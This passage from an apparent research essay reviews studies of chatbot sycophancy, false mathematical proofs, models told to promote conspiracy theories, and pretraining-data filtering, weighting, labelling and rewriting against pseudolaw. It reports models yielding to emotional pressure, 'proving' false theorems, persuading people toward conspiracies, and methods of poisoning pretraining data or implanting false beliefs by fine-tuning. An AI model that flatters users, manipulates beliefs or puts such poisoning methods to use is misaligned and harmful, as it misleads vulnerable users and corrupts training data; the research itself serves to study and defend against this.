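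The models' positions weakened most often on turns that used an emotional appeal (44 per cent), compared with 20 per cent for faulty logic and 22 per cent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so some of the difference may come from when it used them. But if the result holds for real users, someone about to lose a house may get a worse answer than someone who is just curious.

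The simulated user was more stubborn than most people. Tang and colleagues required it to concede nothing and make a new argument every turn. When they replaced it with a fixed script from an earlier benchmark, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50 to 20 per cent. A committed sovereign citizen may be closer to the stubborn user than to the script. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the simulated user and the judge, which could have affected its own score, though a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

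The test measures how well a model defends a fact, whereas Brooks and ChatGPT built a theory together and Brooks kept asking for criticism. *DelusionEval* (2026) comes closer to his situation. The researchers built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots given these histories still showed some of the 16 behaviours associated with such spirals. But the histories contain the original chatbot's answers, so a tested model begins with agreement that it did not write. The results therefore show how a model handles a theory that has already developed, but not whether the model would have helped to develop it.

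Making models more resistant can have a drawback. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran 500 scenarios of ten turns each and found that leading models either drifted into agreement or became cold and detached. They argue that many benchmarks make this worse by counting sympathy as giving in. A chatbot can acknowledge that a foreclosure is frightening without accepting that a notation on the bill will stop it.

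### Proofs of false theorems

When a user asks for a proof, a model can support a false idea with pages of argument that few people can check. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often this happens in *BrokenMath*. They altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make 504 plausible but false statements, which a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked. One original problem was to find every function on very large integers that satisfies f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), for a fixed positive integer c. Only the function that is always zero works, but the altered problem was to prove that another one exists.

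GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still tried to prove 29 per cent of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70 per cent. Errors were much more common on harder problems. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7 per cent when it could not. Users who bring a chatbot a new theory of physics are usually asking about something much harder than a competition problem.

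Petrov and colleagues also tested whether a model is more likely to "prove" a false theorem that it appears to have written itself. They asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its answer with a false one from the benchmark, and then asked for a proof. The rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points. The test is artificial, but it resembles the later stages of the thick-time conversation, when the user asks the model to develop terms it had introduced.

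Telling the models to check each statement first helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 points, but mostly because it solved a corrected version of the problem without clearly flagging the mistake. Someone in Brooks's position could miss a change that a mathematician might notice, and take the result as proof of the original claim.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the developers of the MathArena testing platform, includes a similar test with 87 false statements made from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. The table compares these results with scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

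| Model | Olympiad score | False research statements resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Models that were better at mathematics also resisted more false statements, but GPT-5.4 resisted only about half as many as GPT-5.5, even though their Olympiad scores were nearly the same. Skill at proving true statements is evidently not enough to make a model resist false ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that unsupported claims of proof are especially dangerous for users who aren't experts.

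### Crank papers written with AI

A chatbot can give a crank theory the notation, structure and confident tone of a research paper, so editors can no longer rely on clumsy presentation to identify crank theories. They cannot rely on AI authorship either, because rejecting every AI-written proof would exclude important mathematics. In a 2026 test, the best system got six or seven of ten research problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Models have since proved major theorems.

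There appear to be no published counts of AI-written crank papers from preprint servers or journals. As with court filings, anyone counting them would have to establish both that AI wrote a paper and that its theory was crank rather than just wrong.

Mathematicians can settle some cases with software such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. In physics, Lean could confirm that the thick-time equations follow from their assumptions, but not that planets have thickness shielding. To test that, someone has to name an observation that would count against the theory and then look for it. If the author skips this step and posts the paper online, vocabulary that began in one chat can end up in other models' training data.

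### Chatbots told to promote conspiracy theories

Nobody had instructed ChatGPT to make Brooks believe in chronoarithmics. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied models that were given this kind of instruction. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Earlier experiments had used similar chats only to weaken such beliefs.

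| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | When told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations with or without them. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But very large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of them moved at least 40 points,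 compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 alongside Claude, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory and usually argued against the theory instead, so average belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though only 41 per cent of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with about 89 per cent of Gemini's.

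Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 23 to 6 per cent, and cut the rise in belief by about 60 per cent. Part of the drop in persuasion came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did comply, it still raised belief 64 per cent as much as the standard model did. It could mislead people by selecting true facts and omitting their context.

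Pseudolaw draws false conclusions from real laws and documents, so a safeguard that checked each sentence separately could approve the true statements about birth certificates and miss the false conclusion that a strawman owes the reader's debts.

The new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them and had another copy of it correct the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. But this correction came right after a single conversation, and the participants had been unsure to begin with. Someone who has spent weeks on a theory, or who has paid a guru for it, may be much harder to persuade.

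People were also more cautious about what they would post. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the chat. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would publicly promote it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by about 9 points with either Claude or Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. If people behave the same way on real sites, a chatbot could persuade many of them of a theory in private without a matching rise in the number of pages promoting it.

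## Filtering crank texts out of training data

Developers could try to keep a model from repeating a crank doctrine by removing the doctrine's texts before pretraining. They already discard most of the web, but for other reasons. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight groups, from lists of banned words to hand-picked sources. None of these methods checks whether individual claims are true. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's filters for its Beam model removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the company plans filters for "individual harms". Jia and colleagues call for filters that detect disputed medical claims, a problem they say researchers have barely explored.

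### What each kind of filter would remove

Suppose a corpus contains three documents about the strawman theory: an affidavit on a guru's website, a judgment rejecting the affidavit, and an encyclopedia article about the theory. The table shows what four kinds of filter would probably do to each. Nobody seems to have tested this.

| Filter | Basis for removal | Affidavit | Judgment | Encyclopedia article |
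|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | The page's website is on a list | Removed if the guru's site is listed | Kept | Kept |
| Quality classifier | The text differs from chosen examples of good writing | Could go either way | Could go either way | Kept |
| Topic classifier | The text is about pseudolaw | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Fact-checking model | The text makes false claims | Removed if the model knows the law | Kept if the model can tell quotation from assertion | Kept on the same condition |

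A domain blocklist takes little work to apply and is easy for outsiders to check, but it misses copies on other sites. It also works poorly for news sites, which were among the main sources of support in Jia and colleagues' count. A developer could block a shop that sells enema kits, but would be unlikely to block a newspaper over one credulous article. Comment sections are another gap. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested pages with planted comments, and about half of them passed the quality filters.

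A topic classifier is probably the easiest filter to build, because pseudolaw has a distinctive vocabulary, but it removes texts that criticise the doctrine along with texts that promote it. A fact-checking model could separate the two. Jia and colleagues suggest extending classifiers that other researchers built for claims about COVID-19. A legal version would have to identify which country's law applies and handle phrases that have both a legitimate and a crank use. "Allodial title", for example, means ownership of land held from no superior. It is a genuine term in legal history, but sovereign citizens also use it often.

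Running a large model over billions of pages would be expensive, so a developer would probably use a cheap filter first to pick out suspicious documents.

### Why an accurate filter removes mostly ordinary text

Suppose that a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents contains 1 million crank texts, or 1 in 10,000. If a filter catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other documents, it removes 900,000 crank texts and about 100 million others. Less than 1 per cent of what it removes is crank, because ordinary documents outnumber crank texts by 9,999 to 1.

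A second, more careful classifier could review everything the first one flagged. In the table, it confirms 90 per cent of the crank documents it receives and wrongly confirms either 1 or 10 per cent of the others.

| | Crank documents removed | Other documents removed | Crank share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 900,000 | 100 million | 0.9% |
| Second stage wrongly confirms 1% | 810,000 | 1 million | 45% |
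| Second stage wrongly confirms 10% | 810,000 | 10 million | 7.5% |

The last row is more realistic. The ordinary documents that reach the second stage are those the first stage wrongly flagged, so they will include the hardest cases, such as old contracts and news reports that quote sovereign citizens.

Which documents a filter removes matters more than how many it removes. Losing 100 million documents would shrink the corpus by only 1 per cent, and some experimental filters flag much more. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a word list aimed at discussion of AI flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data.

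Suppose that 500,000 of the ordinary documents criticise the doctrine in its own vocabulary, which gives a support ratio of two-thirds. If both stages treat these critical documents like crank ones, 190,000 crank documents and 95,000 critical ones remain, and the ratio is still two-thirds. If the second stage wrongly confirms only 10 per cent of the critical documents it receives, 455,000 of them remain and the ratio falls to 29 per cent. If models' answers depend more on the ratio than on the count, as Jia and colleagues' weak evidence suggests, a topic filter could remove four-fifths of a doctrine's texts and hardly change a model's answers about it.

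### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used two stages like these to keep models from learning biology related to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples. More than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. For the last phase of training, the list of terms alone would have removed 9.36 per cent of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 per cent.

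The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. On one version of a test about the removed subjects, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

A newer paper, *DETER* (2026), is less encouraging. In it, a model trained without medical text needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions rather than text prediction, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, *DETER* gives more reason to worry about the texts that a filter misses, and the first stage alone misses 100,000 texts in the invented corpus.

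Filtering also did not stop models from using the removed information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot could therefore repeat claims from a guru's page it finds through web search, or from an affidavit a user pastes in, even if its developer had removed every copy of those texts from the training data.

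The two-stage method should carry over to pseudolaw, because a word list can catch its stock phrases. But the classifier would have a harder task, since it would have to separate texts that support pseudolaw from texts that criticize it. O'Brien and colleagues did not need to make that distinction, because a paper that warns about a dangerous technique can teach it as well as one that recommends it.

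Filtering is also less useful against crank doctrines than against laboratory techniques. The details of a technique are hard to guess, but a user who asks how soon a bank must credit an "accepted for value" bill has already supplied most of the theory. A model trained without the phrase could still make up a deadline. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Going along with a user's false premise is such a tendency, so filtering would probably do little to stop it.

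### Removing medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by deleting whole documents or by deleting only the medical words and phrases. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest word-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

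Word-level filtering could let a developer keep the judge's reasoning in a court judgment and exclude the affidavit it quotes. In one version of the method, the model still receives the excluded words as context, but training doesn't adjust it to predict them. The model might then learn that judges reject this kind of text without being trained to write it. Rathi and Radford did not test the method on quotations or false claims.

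Instead of answering health questions with "I don't know," the filtered models produced some answers that were repetitive nonsense and others that were fluent but wrong. One answer listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. These were small models, but the result suggests that a model with no knowledge of the strawman theory might make up an answer when asked about it.

Very large models might not need filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the raw sample. The researchers estimate that, for a full-sized corpus, raw text would give the best results only with about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest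 training run they cite.

Mohri and colleagues expect an exception for false text that looks like good text, such as many documents that call Copenhagen the capital of France, but argue that the web contains little of it. They searched for documents about exam questions in medical genetics and found an average of 2.8 per question that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. But few people campaign against the facts of medical genetics. Among documents that either support or reject Gerson therapy, about half support it, so an average over exam questions is a poor guide to crank doctrines. Mohri and colleagues also judged models mainly by how well they predicted text overall, and a doctrine found in 1 document in 10,000 would barely affect that measure.

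### Whether a model has to see a doctrine to reject it

The main objection to filtering is that a model can't recognise or rebut a doctrine it has never seen. Experiments on toxic language support this. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They then tried to make the models less toxic, using methods including an instruction in the prompt and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity.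 The table shows average toxicity on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | No correction | Instruction | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan started out more toxic but was easier to correct. After weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was after strong steering, with no noticeable harm to its ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering did noticeably harm that ability. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training data. Li and colleagues think that exposure to toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress.

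This applies only partly to crank doctrines. A share of 10 per cent is 1,000 times the share of crank texts in the invented corpus. Abusive language can usually be recognised by its words, but a false legal claim may be written in good legal English. The experiment also had no counterpart to a court judgment, so it can't show whether a model learns to recognise a doctrine better from texts by its adherents or by its critics.

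Rathi and Radford tested the objection more directly. Their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could. After training to refuse health questions, the models trained with medical words removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers suggest that the word-filtered models had learned to detect unfamiliar text. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that a model trained without pseudolaw might detect that an affidavit is unusual and still be unable to distinguish pseudolaw from a genuine but obscure area of law. A refusal also wouldn't explain to someone facing foreclosure why the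 form won't work.

Developers could answer the objection by removing advocacy and keeping rebuttals. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment gives this some support. Corrected posts were no better than neutral text at preventing false claims of arson arrests, but the researchers also asked each model how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. They checked whether the answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100; the true figure was 24. The results were wrong in 86 of 96 checks after false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts. Models that had seen a correction did better than models that had seen nothing on the subject, although none of them gave the right number by the end of training.

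Keeping rebuttals in the training data is also risky. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make the model believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues had similarly found that a notice at the top of each training document, saying the document was false, weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were outrageous. Both results come from fine-tuning. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter asked whether the effect occurs outside experiments, since models also train on fiction. Most models don't present the plots of novels as real events, so ordinary pretraining may be less vulnerable.

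Unlike these notices, the bushfire corrections replaced the false claim with the right facts. The most useful rebuttals to keep may therefore be those that explain the actual rule, rather than those that reprint a claim under a warning. *Meads v. Meads* does both, so a word-level filter could drop the husband's documents from its appendices and keep the rest.

Developers also have to remove false text before training. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then trained them further on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of prompts answered with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress the false answers.

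### Who decides what is crank

A fact-checking filter that relies on the accepted view could remove the better argument, because authorities sometimes dismiss ideas that turn out to be right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and few believed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who blamed a bacterium and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. In March 2020, the World Health Organization announced as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later abandoned. In 1971, an Australian judge ruled that the common law recognised no Aboriginal title to land, but the High Court decided in *Mabo* in 1992 that it did.

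None of these ideas was a crank doctrine. Marshall and Warren offered evidence that their critics could check, and the *Mabo* plaintiffs argued from precedent in the ordinary courts. But a filter has only the text of one document, which may not show whether its writer would accept contrary evidence. *Mabo* is especially difficult for a pseudolaw filter because Indigenous writers also discuss sovereignty, consent and land the Crown took without a treaty. A classifier trained on sovereign-citizen websites might remove their work too.

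Earlier filters have made mistakes of this kind. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the developers of C4 dropped every page containing any word from a list originally made for a search engine's autocomplete feature. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarises that study's finding that the filter was more likely to remove mentions of marginalised groups. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites similar results for minority dialects.

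Some filters remove more text about women, and others remove more about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web pages that mention real people. One word list removed 4.2 per cent of sentences about Western women and 2.3 per cent of those about Western men. A quality filter based on pages popular with Reddit users removed 33.1 per cent of the sentences about these women and 44.6 per cent of those about the men. Their conclusion that filters affect women most therefore holds for word lists and toxicity classifiers but not for quality filters.

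A medical filter could similarly remove patients' accounts. Among Dolma documents that took a side on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective, Jia and colleagues found that 17 per cent were against it, which they attribute to accounts of personal experience. A parent who describes a child's fever after an injection may be telling the truth without believing any crank doctrine.

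Developers could reduce these errors by removing only advocacy for claims that courts or trials have tested and consistently rejected. Pseudolaw fits that rule better than most subjects. Developers could also publish their lists and criteria so that outsiders can find mistakes, but Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports disclose less than older ones, and that some, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention filters for harmful text at all. A published list would show gurus which phrases to avoid, but avoiding them would mean giving up the words their followers search for.

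## Weighting and labelling sources

A developer who keeps a crank text in the training data can still limit its influence by sampling its source less often, attaching a label that names the source, or rewriting the text to explain what is wrong with the doctrine. All three methods leave the doctrine's vocabulary in the corpus, so a model can still learn to recognise the doctrine. Mistakes also do less harm than they would with a filter. If a classifier confuses an Indigenous writer's essay on sovereignty with pseudolaw, a filter deletes the essay, while a lower weight only makes it less likely to appear in training.

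### Changing how often a source appears

Developers combine sources by giving each one a weight:

P(source i) = wᵢnᵢ ÷ Σ wⱼnⱼ

Here nᵢ is the number of documents from source i, wᵢ is the source's weight, and P is the chance that a document drawn for training comes from that source. A weight of 1 uses each document once, a weight of 2 uses each document twice, and a weight of 0.5 keeps a random half. A weight of 0 removes the source entirely, as a filter would.

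Weighting can greatly change a doctrine's support ratio while hardly changing the corpus. Jia and colleagues' estimates imply that Dolma contains about 7,200 documents in favour of Gerson therapy and 6,600 against it. Halving the supporting documents to 3,600 and doubling the opposing ones to 13,200 would lower the support ratio from 52 to 21 per cent. The corpus would grow by 3,000 documents, which at 1,000 tokens each is about a millionth of Dolma.

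This assumes that the developer can sort documents by the side they take. Weights normally apply to whole sources, which is less precise. The table again uses the invented corpus of 10 billion documents, of which 1 million support the strawman theory and 500,000 oppose it.

| Source | Weight | Supporting documents, before and after | Opposing documents, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherents' own sites | 0.5 | 700,000 → 350,000 | 0 |
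| News sites and forums | 1 | 300,000 → 300,000 | 300,000 → 300,000 |
| Courts and encyclopedias | 2 | 0 | 200,000 → 400,000 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 → 650,000 | 500,000 → 700,000 |

The support ratio now falls from 67 to 48 per cent, whereas sorting by side would have lowered it to 33. This method also adds more text, because it doubles every page from the courts and encyclopedias, including those on other subjects. If these sources hold 50 million pages, the corpus grows by half a per cent.

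Nobody seems to have tested such weights on a crank doctrine. In Krestnikov's small mathematical models, the preference for a consistent false rule depended on the rule's share of the training data, which suggests the weights would help. But a weight of 2 only repeats the same words, and Slocum and colleagues found that their implanted claims carried over to new tasks in large part because the documents were varied. Two copies of *Meads v. Meads* would probably teach a model less than one copy and a good article about the case.

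Automatic methods are unlikely to find the right weights. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods need a list of categories, usually a coarse one, and a measure of prediction error to reduce. Pseudolaw would rarely have its own category, and there is too little of it to affect the measure much, so a developer would have to set its weight by hand.

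### What a model can learn from a label

A label might let a model learn for itself which sources deserve more weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version with invented biographies that gave facts such as birth date, university and employer. One-eighth of the training text described people who each appeared at least 100 times. The other seven-eighths was "junk" about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. The researchers estimated how much the models had stored about the people in the useful eighth.

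The table shows how far this amount fell compared with training on data that had no junk and mentioned each person 100 times. The label was a single special token at the start of every useful passage.

| Appearances per person | Fall without the label | Fall with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | – |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | – |

Nobody told the models that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to web pages would let a model identify the knowledge-rich sites on its own.

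The effect is large, but the junk in this experiment was not false. It described different people from the useful text, so it never contradicted it, and the useful text was useful only because its facts recurred. Junk about 1,000 people, repeated constantly, did no harm. Pseudolaw sites also repeat a few claims constantly, so a model that learned to favour sources with recurring facts might store pseudolaw efficiently.

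Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web pages by putting each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90 per cent of training. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 per cent with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 per cent.

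One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, where the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent. This is the study's most relevant result, but the researchers trained only one model per setting, so a gain of this size could be chance.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7 per cent. The labels therefore only needed to show which pages belonged together, and probably did not work by marking some sites as trustworthy. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to give more weight to useful groups, or may simply have organised the text better without learning anything about quality.

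Later studies found limits to the method. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up training but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. A label of just "reliable" or "unreliable" would be about as coarse as possible. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where news articles came from, partly because web addresses often reveal the country. Knowing the country could help with law, where a correct answer in Alberta may be wrong in Queensland.

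### When the label is missing

Gao and colleagues end training with a stage without labels because people who ask a chatbot about a debt do not put a domain name in front of the question. A model that had labels throughout training averaged only 50.3 per cent on unlabelled questions, well below the ordinary model.

A developer could also add a label to every prompt. In one test of common-sense questions, the model trained with labels scored 54.7 per cent when the prompt had no domain name, 60.9 per cent when it began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with that of 4chan. Invented addresses also helped. But these models had not been trained as assistants, and Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with post-training. Every chatbot goes through post-training, which could strengthen or erase the effect.

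Training with labels may also make a model worse at handling prompts without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that labelled training can impair a model's ability to infer hidden context from a short prompt. In the earlier formula, the estimate of P(source | prompt) gets worse when the prompt has few clues. For a crank doctrine, this could help or hurt. The model might be less likely to continue a one-line question as an adherent would, but also less likely to recognise the doctrine.

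Labelling search results does not seem to be a substitute. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a "Low" reliability label reduced one model's use of the results only from 66.0 to 63.6 per cent, despite an instruction in the prompt to consider the labels.

### Learning which source to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to the problem of false claims, because their unreliable source contradicted the rest of the training data. The experiment had four steps:

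1. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.
2. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements of what each string stood for and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the same people. Statements that opened with one tag always agreed with the answers. Statements that opened with another tag never did.
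3. They trained the model on statements about new strings, with the same two tags but no questions.
4. They asked it questions about the new strings.

The model answered better when the new statement had the reliable tag, although nothing in the third step rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

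When the tags in the experiment were right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement agreed with the other documents. It learned false statements with the reliable tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), which trains models on quiz questions with a cue beside one option, warns of a similar problem, that reliable labels can silently control a model's behaviour.

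Reliable websites can host unreliable pages. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published an article that treated bixonimania as real. When a court posts filings online, a pseudolaw adherent's affidavit appears under the court's domain name. A developer could label pages with their full URLs, which worked as well as domain names in Gao and colleagues' tests, but these may not distinguish a court's judgments from litigants' filings if the court keeps both in the same folder.

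New sources are a problem too. On one set of questions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did better with statements under a tag it had never encountered than under the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and a version trained in a single stage did better with the reliable tag. If the first result carried over to web pages, a model would give more weight to a pseudolaw guru's new site than to a court's site labelled reliable.

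A model can learn which sources are reliable this way only from agreement between documents, and adherents' documents agree with one another a good deal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model by seeming consistent. The method therefore depends on the corpus containing enough accurate text that contradicts the doctrine, so the choice of weights still matters.

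Adherents would object that any scheme that favours courts and medical journals assumes the institutions they reject. The objection has little force when a model is asked to predict what will happen in a pseudolaw case. A court decides whether the bank can take the house, so a model that gives more weight to court pages should predict the outcome correctly even if the adherent is right that the court has no authority. Medical institutions, however, don't determine whether a treatment works. A model that had learned to favour official health sites would probably have repeated the World Health Organization's early mistake about airborne COVID-19.

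### Rewriting the text

Rewriting changes what a page claims but keeps its subject. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote unsafe web text. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then had a small Llama model rewrite those scored 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts, conversations and other formats that explain why the subject is sensitive. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and those dialogues into short educational articles. The rewritten pages alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

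The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material. After the usual safety training, they trained the models further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safeguards, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
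| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and educational articles | 20.0% |

Removing the unsafe pages made the models slightly worse, which is consistent with the objection to filtering. Rewriting the pages helped, and adding the refusals and articles helped more. But each row of the table includes the changes from the rows before it, so the table can't show how well the articles would have worked alone.

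Maini and colleagues also scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining, and the success rate fell to about 8 per cent. Adding the tag only in later training left the rate at about 30 per cent. The tag can also help when labels are missing. As the model writes, software can check how likely the tag is to follow each possible continuation and discard the half with the highest likelihood. A developer could try the same with a tag for pseudolaw, though this might also block a quotation that the model needs to explain the theory.

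*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changing pretraining data as a potentially powerful way to control what models can do and tend to do. Maini and colleagues' results support this for harmful requests. But they did not measure whether the models believed false claims, and a polite question about which form to file is not a harmful request as they use the term.

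A rewritten page can also lose the facts that made it worth keeping. One page in the study describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child, and the part that Maini and colleagues print mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A rewritten pseudolaw guide would need to keep the phrase "accepted for value", or a model trained on it could not connect the phrase with the explanation. The rewriting model would also have to get the law right, and a small one might replace one false rule with another.

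Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment is the closest test of rewriting on real misinformation. When they asked for public briefings about the fires, claims of arson arrests appeared in seven of nine answers from models trained on the false posts, but in none from models trained on corrected versions or on neutral text. The briefings therefore do not show that rewriting a false post works better than removing it.

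### Whether a document marked false still teaches its content

A developer might leave the affidavit as it is and put a notice at the top saying it is false. This takes less work than rewriting and preserves the doctrine's exact wording. Slocum and colleagues tested several such markings while implanting false claims, some outrageous (gravity follows an inverse cube law) and some plausible (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air).

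| Marking | Format | Effect on belief in the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the text is false | Document | Weakened only outrageous claims |
| Notice listing the false parts | Document | Weakened only outrageous claims |
| Notice that the text is false | Chat | Weakened only outrageous claims |
| Instruction to pretend that the claims are true | Document | Blocked outrageous claims and partly weakened others |
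| Instruction to pretend that the claims are true | Chat | Blocked all the claims |

When the researchers asked whether the documents carrying notices were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false, but training on the documents still implanted the plausible claims. Even the label "a fake document from Makebelievistan" made no difference to those claims. Most pseudolegal claims also sound plausible, so a notice would probably do little to stop training from implanting them.

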